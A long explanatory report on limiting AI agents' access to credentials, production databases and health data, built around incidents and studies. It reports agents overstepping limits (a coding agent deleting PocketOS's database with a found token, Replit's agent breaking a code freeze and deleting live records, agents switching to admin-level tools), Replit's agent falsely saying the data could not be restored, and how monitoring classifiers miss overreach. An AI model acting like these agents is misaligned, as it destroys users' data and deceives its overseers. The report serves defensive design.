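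In Railway's account, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API accepted it as it would have from any script. He says that the backups weren't lost but looked unavailable because the deletion had cascaded to them, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Railway restored the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about whether recovery was possible, so the backups were of little use to his customers that Saturday.

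They also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available, although he concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API*, the company's documentation, supports part of each claim. An account token can do anything its owner can do. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment within a project. These tokens differ in where they work, and the documentation offers no way to restrict any of them to particular actions. (Railway also has a sign-in system for outside applications, in which the user approves specific permissions.)

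So Crane was wrong to say that every token had root access, but right that he couldn't have made an ordinary token only for domains. A project token might not have protected the database, because custom domains usually belong to the live service, and a token for managing them would probably have covered production, where the volume was. To remove the risk, the token would have needed limits on its actions, like the ones Qovery now offers.

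Different controls could have stopped the deletion at different points:

| What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete a volume while working on staging. | A harness rule that holds destructive calls until a person approves them |
| It found a token in an unrelated file. | Storing the token off the machine, or letting the agent read only the files for its task |
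| The token still worked. | A short expiry time |
| A token made for domains could delete a volume. | A token limited to domain operations |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately. | A delay, or a confirmation that the agent could not give itself |
| The backups appeared to go too. | Backups that the same token could not affect |

PocketOS could have applied the first two controls itself. A list of forbidden files probably wouldn't have been enough for the second, because Crane didn't know how powerful the token was and so had no reason to list the file that held it. Default deny would have worked better, since it would have let the agent read only what the staging task needed.

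Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), its changelog for 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and that it will review how it presents token scopes. These delays would have reduced the PocketOS deletion to a brief outage, but they neither prevent nor undo unwanted reading. Anyone who finds an account token can still use it to look up whatever its owner can.

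Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. His claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. An agent can misuse a permitted tool, and an agent with a shell can bypass the server if it finds an old token in a file.

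### Using a key without holding it

An agent can use a key without being able to read it, so keys can be hidden even from agents that need them for their work. Without the use of a key, an agent could fix the late reminders but would have to leave the release to a person, and an agent that can't log in to anything is of little use in operations.

The simplest way to keep a deployment key from an agent is to let another system hold it. Many hosting services, including Railway, can deploy a project automatically whenever a chosen branch of its code changes. If the clinic company sets this up, its agent can propose a fix, a person can approve the merge, and the release system can deploy the result with a key that the agent never sees. The approval then controls deployment as well as the code. If the company later lets the agent merge small fixes without approval, it also lets the agent deploy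 them.

This works for a single well-defined action, but an investigating agent may need to log in to many systems in an unpredictable order. Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent to deal with this after the agent issued itself a GitHub token. The agent's commands now run apart from the harness, in a small virtual machine where the agent can install programs and edit files but can't reach the harness's code or the platform's own secrets.

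Programs inside the virtual machine still need to log in, so Microsoft gives them handles. A handle is a piece of text that stands in for a credential and is worthless on its own. If the clinic company's agent used the same system, it would push a fix to GitHub like this:

1. The agent runs the usual `git push` command in the virtual machine.
2. Git asks for a credential in its normal way and receives a handle.
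3. Git puts the handle in its request to GitHub. The request has to leave through a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine that the agent can't alter.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, that the request is going to the approved repository, that it only pushes the approved branch, and that nobody has used the handle before.
5. If all the checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.
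6. The handle stops working once the request is complete.

The real credential never enters the virtual machine, so it can't end up in the agent's context, a log or a saved command. The second premise of the argument therefore no longer holds. The agent can copy the handle, but the copy works only at the proxy and for only one request. Git and the other tools didn't need rewriting, because they still request credentials as before.

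Microsoft also uses a simpler defence, blocking the agent from contacting unapproved addresses, but considers it insufficient because a key can be leaked through an approved one. For example, an agent that works with code has to reach GitHub, where anyone can publish text on a public page. A planted instruction could have the agent post a key there. Handles avoid this problem because the agent doesn't have the key.

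Handles have limits too. A proxy that verifies the branch can't check the quality of the code, so the agent can still push a bad fix. Microsoft reports that it recently closed a gap in its controls that let the agent reach a blocked action through another channel. The proxy also protects only the credentials put behind it. The token in PocketOS's unrelated file would still have worked unless the proxy also rejected requests that carried their own credentials.

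Keeping the real keys behind one service gives attackers a single valuable target, and the October attack on Railway shows how bad a breach of such a place can be. The arrangement still seems worthwhile for most organisations, because a key store runs a small amount of fixed code that people can review, whereas an agent's machine runs whatever the agent writes. Microsoft's account makes a persuasive case for the design but doesn't report how often the proxy wrongly blocks a request or lets a harmful one through.

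### One needed token among forbidden ones

NordLayer's other case involved a quality assurance engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. Following the project's instructions, the assistant looked in a `.env` file for the GitLab access token it needed. TechRadar reports that the same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI provider.

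A rule covering the whole file would either prevent the assistant from doing the review or give it the passwords too. A rule for individual lines would be hard to enforce against a shell, which can read the file in many ways.

An agent that is denied access to a file might well expose passwords stored elsewhere. In one session, the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that had no `.env` file, so it printed all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. The company would therefore have to restrict the environment variables as well as the file, for example by starting the assistant in a session that contains only a short list of variables.

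The better fix is to separate the credentials, as TechRadar's article also recommends. The company could put the GitLab token in its own file and move the production passwords to a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them only to approved programs. The assistant could then read only that token, and with a proxy it wouldn't need to read even that. The drawback is mostly the tedious work of finding and changing every program that expects the passwords in the old file.

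Keeping credentials from agents also makes some faults harder to diagnose. If reminders are late because a program has the wrong password, an agent that can't open the settings may not be able to tell. A small tool could report which settings exist and whether a login succeeds, without revealing any values. That would give an agent much of what it needs to investigate a mismatch like the one at PocketOS.

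### Secrets in ordinary results

Separating credentials doesn't help when a secret turns up somewhere unexpected. During one investigation, Azure SRE Agent found a credential that somebody had committed to a customer's code repository. It quoted the credential in its investigation summary and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. Microsoft observes that nobody's plan for rotating credentials (replacing them so that old copies stop working) covers either place.

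Handles can't prevent this, because they protect the credentials an agent uses to log in, and this secret was in a repository the agent had permission to read. Logs and query results can cause the same problem. Suppose the clinic company's reminder program writes its connection string to the error log whenever it fails to reach the database. An agent that opens the log to find out why reminders are late will then have the database password in its context, even if the company has blocked every `.env` file and SSH directory.

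Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the output reaches the model. But the filter can remove only the secrets it detects. Many API keys are fairly easy to detect because they have a distinctive prefix or are long random strings, but passwords that people choose can look like any other word. Apiiro found that two popular secret scanners mostly missed passwords typed into ordinary commands, and a filter that relies on similar patterns would probably miss them in logs too.

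An organisation can reduce what the filter has to catch by removing secrets from repositories and fixing programs that write them to logs. The clinic company would do better to stop its reminder program from printing the connection string than to rely on a filter to spot it, since this would also hide the password from everyone who reads the log. A filter will catch some of the secrets that nobody has found yet, and the organisation has to treat any that reach an agent's context as exposed.

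## Why production databases and regulated data are kept from agents

Rule 4 of the clinic company's policy also keeps the agent out of the production patients table, for two reasons. The table belongs to a live system, and the clinics can't work if somebody damages it. It also contains diagnoses, and revealing one to someone who shouldn't have it does harm even if the table is intact.

Either reason can apply without the other. The production database also has a table of appointment prices, which the clinics publish on their websites. An agent can read this table without disclosing anything private, but emptying it would stop every clinic from sending bills. Suppose an engineer who can't reproduce the late reminders copies 200 real patients' records into staging. No clinic depends on staging, so if an agent wrecked it, the company would lose an afternoon of work. But an agent that reads the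 copied rows puts 200 people's health records in its context.

| | Damage stops the clinics' work | Damage is a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure does harm** | The production patients table | Real patients copied into staging, or named in a log |
| **Disclosure is harmless** | The production price table | Made-up patients in staging |

The company's policy handles the price table and the copied patient records badly. The agent can't read the prices because no rule permits it, but it can read the copied records because rule 2 allows access to every table in staging. Rule 4 doesn't prevent this because it names only the production table.

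Restricting an agent's access to a system is enough to protect that system from damage, but regulated data (data whose disclosure is restricted by law or binding industry rules) can be copied elsewhere, so the company needs rules that apply wherever the records go. It could tag sensitive tables and forbid the agent to read anything with the tag. This works only if whoever copies a table also tags the copy, and it is little use for logs, where a patient's name may appear in an error message.

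### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database on Replit, a service where people build and publish software by describing what they want. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses. The reported harm was data loss, with no mention of a leak.

Lemkin had been building an app for about nine days and had already complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false reports. He then told the agent that there was a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes part of his instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The freeze was only an instruction in a prompt, so nothing enforced it.

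During the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It could do so because the app had only one database, so the agent's experiments in development ran on production data. SaaStr, the victim, writes in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that the team had never imagined that the preview and the live app shared their data.

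When asked what had happened, the agent said it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty. Like the apology after the PocketOS deletion, this is weak evidence of the cause. More importantly, the agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database and that the agent had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked. Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually, but his own post is better evidence.

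The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. It still gave a plausible answer about rollbacks, and Lemkin nearly accepted it. An organisation should not rely on the agent that caused the damage for recovery instructions.

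Lemkin went back to work on the app, and on 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service. Seconds later, The Register reports, the agent broke the freeze again. He also found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database.

It isn't clear which instruction Lemkin repeated eleven times. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quotes his remark about the warnings just after describing a different error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

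Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Storyboard18's *Replit CEO apologises after AI tool deletes company data, fakes 4,000 profiles* (2025) reports that he apologised to Lemkin and offered a refund. He also promised that Replit would separate development databases from production ones, make the agent consult Replit's documentation, and add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. The separation was soon available in a test version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

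The separation is the most valuable of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. The planning mode is weaker because, as SaaStr points out, it gives users a safe place to talk but doesn't enforce a freeze once they leave it.

Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, says the agent can't modify the production database. The live app and the development workspace both find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which holds a different address in each. Under the previous system, a copied app kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

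The agent can still read production data for most apps, so Replit's separation protects against the kind of damage Lemkin suffered but does little to prevent disclosure.

### Degrees of database access

An organisation can choose among several arrangements between full access and a complete ban. Each of them leaves something open.

| Control | How it limits the agent | What it still lets through |
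|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | The agent works on a development database with its own address and password. | Real records that people copy across, and production passwords that the agent finds |
| Read-only role | The database server refuses changes from the agent's account. | Every record the account can read, and queries that slow the live system |
| Read replica | The agent queries a copy that the server keeps up to date. | The same records, slightly out of date |
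| View | The agent sees the results of a saved query in place of the full table. | Everything in the columns and rows that the query selects |
| Row and column rules | The server hides records or fields according to who is asking. | Personal details in a permitted field, such as free-text notes |
| Masking | The server replaces sensitive values with blanks or partial values. | Values that the agent can work out by filtering on them |
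| Query limits | The server or harness caps the time or number of rows for each query. | Many small queries that add up to the whole table |
| Staged writes | The agent drafts a change, and a person approves it after a test. | Errors that the reviewer misses, and real records in the test copy |

To investigate the late reminders, the clinic company's agent mainly needs to compare appointment times with the times when reminders went out. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, an administrator could give it that and nothing else:

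```sql
CREATE VIEW reminder_times AS
  SELECT appointment_id, clinic_id, starts_at, reminder_sent_at
  FROM appointments;

CREATE ROLE ops_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON reminder_times TO ops_agent;
ALTER ROLE ops_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The first command creates a view with four columns. The next two create an account for the agent and let it read the view. PostgreSQL checks access to the underlying table against the permissions of the view's owner, so the agent needs no access to the table itself. The last command sets a default limit that stops any query after five seconds. An agent that can send any command can raise this limit, so the company needs to enforce the cap somewhere else, for example in the harness.

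The time limit matters because reading can take a live system down. If the appointments table has two million rows and the agent joins it to itself without a matching condition, the server has to work through four trillion pairs. In PostgreSQL, a slow query also holds a lock that blocks changes to the table's structure while it runs. If an engineer then tries to add a column, that command waits for the agent's query. Every later query on the table waits behind the engineer's command, so the clinics' screens freeze even though the agent has changed nothing.

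A read replica keeps this load off the live server. Its data lags slightly behind, as Replit warns in its documentation, so an agent that checks whether a reminder has just gone out may get the wrong answer. The replica also contains every diagnosis in the original.

Masking can also fail because some systems mask only the output of a query, so the agent can still filter on the hidden column. If it asks for patients born on a certain date whose diagnosis is epilepsy and gets one row back, it knows that patient has epilepsy even though the diagnosis column is blank. An agent can also get around a row limit by repeating queries. With a cap of 500 rows per query, it can read 150,000 records in 300 queries.

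For changes to production, staged writes are usually the best choice. When a user publishes an app on Replit, the platform flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app against a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. The user still has to review the changes carefully, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column if the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename. The migrated copy is also another place where real records are stored.

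These controls work best together, and they make some of the company's bans unnecessary. In the earlier example, rule 4 stopped the agent from counting blank diagnoses for the database administrator. A view that returned only the number of blanks in the whole table would give the administrator the count without showing the agent any diagnoses.

### What the law restricts

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, has a minimum-necessary standard that is close to least privilege. An organisation that uses, discloses or requests health information "must make reasonable efforts" to limit it to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The law applies to covered entities, such as most clinics and insurers, and to business associates, which handle health information on their behalf. The clinic company is a business associate. The standard has exceptions, including one for disclosures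 to a provider who is treating the patient, but that one doesn't cover an agent repairing a reminder system.

HIPAA also requires covered entities to identify which groups of their workers need access to information, which categories they need, and under what conditions. An organisation can do the same for an agent's role. The phrase "reasonable efforts" allows for some reading beyond what is necessary, but it would be hard to defend giving the agent the whole patients table when four columns of appointment times are enough.

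The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires all personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a principle called data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)). Article 9 also prohibits processing special categories of data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of its listed conditions applies. These conditions include explicit consent and the provision of health care by people bound to secrecy. An organisation that wants an agent to use a diagnosis must therefore meet one of these conditions and limit how much of the data the agent sees.

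Card numbers come under PCI DSS, a security standard that the card companies impose by contract. Its seventh requirement restricts access to card data by "business need to know" and calls for access systems that deny everything by default. Several of its more detailed rules bear directly on agents:

- Accounts used by software get only the privileges that the software needs to work.
- People may query stored card data only through programs that limit them by role. Only the responsible administrators may query it directly.
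- Screens show at most the digits that identify the card's issuer and the last four, except to staff with a business need for more.
- Nobody may use live card numbers in a test environment unless it has the same protection as production.
- A merchant may not keep the card's three- or four-digit security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form.

Giving an agent a general database client and an engineer's login would likely conflict with the rule on queries. The rule on test environments addresses the problem illustrated by the 200 patients in staging, and it is stricter than many companies' own policies.

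### When an outside model receives the record

When an agent reads a record, the record usually goes to the company that runs the model, as part of the agent's context. HIPAA defines disclosure to include transferring information or giving access to it in any way "outside the entity holding the information". Sending a patient's record to an outside model is therefore a disclosure, even if nobody at that company looks at it.

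The disclosure can still be lawful. A provider that receives health information to do work for the clinic company also becomes a business associate, so the company must first have a business associate agreement with it. This contract limits what the provider may do with the information and requires it to protect the information and report breaches. A promise not to retain prompts doesn't replace the contract.

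Under the GDPR, sending the record is processing, and the provider's legal role depends on what it does with the data. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority, applies this distinction to the services that an agent calls:

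| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up opening hours, with nothing that identifies the user | None under data protection law |
| Sends personal data to a model or translation service for processing | Processor |
| Sends a patient's treatment costs to an insurer under an insurance contract | Separate controller |

A model that runs entirely on the organisation's own machines does not bring an outside party into the handling of the data. The organisation must still limit what the agent reads to the data its task requires, because reading data counts as processing it.

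Under Article 28, a processor needs a contract that binds it to documented instructions. It may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorisation. The clinic company processes patient data for its clinics, so it needs their authorisation before it sends any of it to a model provider. If the provider then trained a model on the records for its own purposes, it would act as a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis. AEPD warns organisations to check for this and says they must tell people about new recipients of their data.

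These contracts determine who may receive a record, but they don't justify sending more of it than the task requires. A clinic company with a perfect agreement would still violate the minimum-necessary standard if its agent read every diagnosis to find a time-zone error.

### How regulators apply minimisation to agents

It is hard to define what information is "necessary" for an agent whose next step nobody can predict. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. They need a justifiable reason for the agent to use it. The report compares this to least privilege and suggests masking personal information or having the agent ask permission before it opens any. Elsewhere, the report cites connecting agents to databases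 they don't need as an example of poor implementation.

The companies and experts that the ICO consulted disagreed about how much information to give agents. Some wanted users to decide at the start what an agent may see for each purpose, and perhaps to allow more as it proves reliable. Others preferred to give it plenty of context immediately, because agents work better with more information. The regulator accepts that it is still unclear how to meet both aims technically. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI* notes that the ICO's report isn't formal guidance, so it is better read as a sign of the regulator's thinking.

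Guidelines from the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, followed on 18 February. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes AEPD as the first authority in Europe to publish such detailed guidance on agents. AEPD illustrates data minimisation with an agent that needs to know whether an employee is invited to an event. The agent could download the guest list and search it, which would expose everyone else's name, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. Both methods give the same answer, and the designer of the task decides which one the agent uses.

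Investigating a fault can justify giving an agent broad access to timings, error codes and settings, but it doesn't justify letting the agent read names and diagnoses when it can ask a narrower question. This limit will sometimes hide the cause of a fault. For example, if reminders are late only for patients whose names contain an accent, an agent that can't see names would miss it. The company could then widen the agent's access for an hour, or have an engineer look at a few records and describe the pattern to the agent.

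### Records without names

Removing names often leaves more personal information than people expect. The four-column view has no names, but it would still fail HIPAA's simpler test for de-identified data. That test requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including unique codes and every date about a person more precise than the year, and the view contains both. If one of the clinics treats only cancer, an appointment there also suggests a diagnosis. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether an agent could infer special category data in this way, even when its task doesn't call for any.

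Totals can disclose individual records too. Suppose the company lets the agent see only counts and refuses any count below ten. The agent queries the database and learns that 41 patients at one clinic have diabetes, and that 40 of those were born after 1935. Both counts are allowed, but anyone who knows that the clinic has just one patient born in 1935 or earlier can now infer that this patient has diabetes. Adding a little random noise to each answer makes this inference unreliable, but an agent can repeat a query many times and average the results unless the system limits the total number of queries. A fixed set of reports is safer than letting the agent compose its own counts.

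Pseudonymised records replace each name with a code, and someone keeps the information that links the two. Under the GDPR, these records are personal data for anyone who can reasonably make that link. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same records might not be personal data for a recipient who can't. They are clearly personal data for the clinic company, which holds the table of codes. If the agent can also query that table, it can look up the names, so the codes don't protect them.

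According to a notice republished by Europrivacy, Italy's data protection authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million on 23 September 2026 over a database covering roughly one million patients of 800 family doctors. IQVIA had called the data anonymous, but the regulator found that each patient had a persistent identifier, which made it possible to follow the person over time. Combined with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, the identifier could single out individuals. The database also directly identified about 3,370 patients, apparently by accident. No agent was involved, but an agent with access to such a database could quickly combine these details.

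Official EU guidance on pseudonymising and anonymising data is incomplete. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 (EDPB, 2026). Europrivacy reports that the board's guidelines on anonymisation were still unfinished in April 2026, when the board set up a team to speed them up.

Embeddings can also expose personal data, although they look even less like it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and agents use embeddings to search large collections for passages with a similar meaning. In 2023, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that they could often reconstruct short passages word for word from the embeddings alone, and could recover patients' full names from embedded clinical notes. An organisation should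 therefore give a store of embeddings the same protection as the documents it was made from.

An agent's long-term memory can also expose personal data. AEPD describes a customer service agent that saves past complaints to help it handle later ones. Each new case then involves the data of earlier, unrelated customers. If the memory isn't divided, a customer might also extract someone else's details with a cleverly worded message. In its guidelines, AEPD asks organisations to question whether the agent needs those personal details. For example, an agent can remember that refunds over €100 need a manager without storing anything that identifies a customer. Organisations also have to be able to find and delete a person's data in these stores, because people keep their legal rights over it.

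### A support agent and one customer's record

Some agents must read regulated data to do their job. Suppose the clinic company builds a second agent that answers patients' questions about their appointments. The agent's role needs access to every patient's records, since any patient might write in, but each conversation should involve only one patient. If the agent's tool accepts any patient number, a mistake or a planted instruction can lead the agent to open the wrong record.

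The company can prevent this by not letting the model choose the patient. When the patient logs in, the harness attaches the verified patient number to the session. The agent's tool for fetching appointments has no field for a patient number, and a row rule in the database returns only records that match the session. The agent therefore can't retrieve another patient's records, whatever text it produces. Column rules can also hide the diagnosis, which the agent doesn't need to move an appointment.

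AEPD recommends a rough check for agents called the rule of 2. Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of these three things: take input from uncontrolled sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. An agent that answers emails on its own could fail the check, because a stranger's email might contain instructions to send out private records.

A strict reading of the check would also rule out the support agent, which reads messages, opens a health record and replies on its own. But the check treats access to one record the same as access to a million. If the agent can open only the record of the person asking, a hostile message gains the attacker little. The design still depends on the login, since anyone who gets into a patient's account can question the agent about that patient. It also assumes that the agent carries nothing over from one session to the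 next and can send replies only to the logged-in patient.

### Synthetic data as a substitute

Many of these problems disappear if the agent works with invented patient records, which are usually the best option for writing and testing code. The clinic company already fills staging with them. A leak exposes no real patients, nobody needs to sign a data agreement, and the agent can delete the whole table without consequences.

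Investigating faults is harder, because synthetic data contains only the oddities that its makers thought of. Suppose the reminders are late because one clinic's time zone is stored under an obsolete abbreviation. A program that generates synthetic data would give every clinic a valid time zone, so the agent could test the reminder code in staging and find nothing wrong.

An organisation can make synthetic data more realistic by training a generator on the real records, but this brings back some of the original risk. The generator may reproduce a rare combination, such as an unusual diagnosis in a small village, closely enough to identify the patient. The organisation needs to check the generated data before treating it as anonymous.

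Invented records can also mislead people if they aren't labelled. Lemkin complained in part that made-up data had hidden the bugs in his app. Replit lets users start a production database with their development data, and warns that this may include test accounts and sample records.

For the clinic company, synthetic patients are a good default for the agent's everyday work. When a fault appears only in production, the agent can use the view of appointment times, and an engineer can check the few records the agent can't explain. The engineer should then add an invented clinic with the same obsolete time zone to staging, so that the agent can reproduce the fault there if it returns.

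## Where the rule is enforced, and how well it holds

An enforcement point is where a person or system checks an agent's request and can stop it. The clinic company could enforce its ban on the production patients table by stating it in the agent's prompt, asking an engineer to approve requests, changing a setting in the harness, or giving the agent a database account without permission to read the table. These options differ in how much of a request they can check, and therefore in which forbidden requests they miss.

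| Enforcement point | What it sees | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Everything in the agent's context | Actions that the model decides against | Anything the model does anyway |
| Human approval | The command or plan on the screen | Any action that waits for an answer | Effects that the screen doesn't show, and requests that nobody reads |
| Classifier | Chosen parts of the session | Actions that look harmful or unauthorised | A share of harmful actions, which tests can estimate |
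| Harness rule | The tool's name and inputs | Every call that matches a pattern | Other calls with the same effect |
| Operating-system sandbox | Each attempt by a program to open a file or a connection | Access to files and networks by any command inside it | Tools that run outside it, and damage to remote systems over a permitted connection |
| Network proxy | The destination, and sometimes the content | Traffic to unapproved addresses | Misuse of approved addresses |
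| The resource's own access control | The account, the operation and the record | Anything the account may not do, by any route | Harmful actions that the account may perform |

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction can express almost any rule, but it works only if the model follows it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files that developers had written for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules it extracted had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how exact the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, but no permission pattern can enforce "Never commit secrets", because none inspects the contents of a commit. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer isn't told which one the software can enforce. Some teams may enforce their rules by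 other means, which the paper didn't measure.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how often models break an explicit instruction about which tools they may use. Its 200 tasks were designed to tempt an agent with one role into using a tool that belonged to another role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. Each model faced the tasks under three conditions. In the unfiltered condition, it saw both roles' tools with no guidance. In the prompted condition, it saw the same tools and an instruction that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the governed condition, a proxy between the agent and the tools showed it only the permitted ones and also checked every call. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

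| Model | Unfiltered | Prompted | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy hides forbidden tools and refuses any call to them, so its result of zero was certain in advance. That result would not have held if an attacker had forged the agent's identity or if the agent had passed the job to another agent with wider permissions.

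The prompted results probably overstate the problem. The test forced the models to pick a tool every time, so they couldn't decline. When Uppala ran separate tests without this restriction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy. The other two models are small and old. A current flagship model would probably break the instruction less often, but even with a low failure rate, an agent that makes hundreds of calls could still break it.

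Agents take more access than they need even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any one of the tools could complete the task, but three had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, such as an administrator's override. A narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on its first use and worked on the next. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broad tool while it still had a narrow one left to try.

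Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool over a narrow one in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B was the worst at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were much more likely to choose a broad tool after other tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to one in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to enrol a student in a course. When the enrolment service is briefly unavailable, the agent switches to an administrative tool that skips the usual checks, although two ordinary tools remain.

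An instruction to prefer narrow tools and retry them reduced this behaviour, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help either. Over-privileged choices fell slightly in one model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, but rose in another, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing the rate to 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts, with little loss on general tests. Broad tools always worked at once in the simulation, which made escalation attractive, so the exact rates may not carry over to real systems. Even the best of these trained models still took unnecessary access in nearly a fifth of scenarios, so an organisation that wants a firm limit has to remove the broad tools.

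### Human approval

An approval request pauses the agent until a person answers. The person may have information that no software has, such as that a clinic is about to open, but has to judge from what the request displays, which is usually a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, describes a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper attributes part of the problem in 105 of the reports to user review, most often because the user had switched approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of requests.

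Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace this check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. If the clinic company's agent deletes a staging table while it tests a fix, the engineer reviewing the fix sees only the changed lines.

People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless, a habit called approval fatigue. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

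Code review shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits this pattern better than reviewers learning that the agents' code was good.

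### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that judges an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. The harness applies its ordinary rules. File reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without reaching the classifier.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands, the classifier gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking.
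3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they might contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job's name in a search result or made it up.

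Auto mode is a weak control on reading. Its block rules cover searching credential stores for a usable key, but ordinary file reads never reach the classifier. A company that doesn't want an agent to read a file of keys still needs a rule against reading it.

In Anthropic's tests, the full procedure wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's own employees, compared with 8.5% for the quick stage alone. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The 17% is the most relevant figure for an organisation worried about an overeager agent, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to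 clean up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

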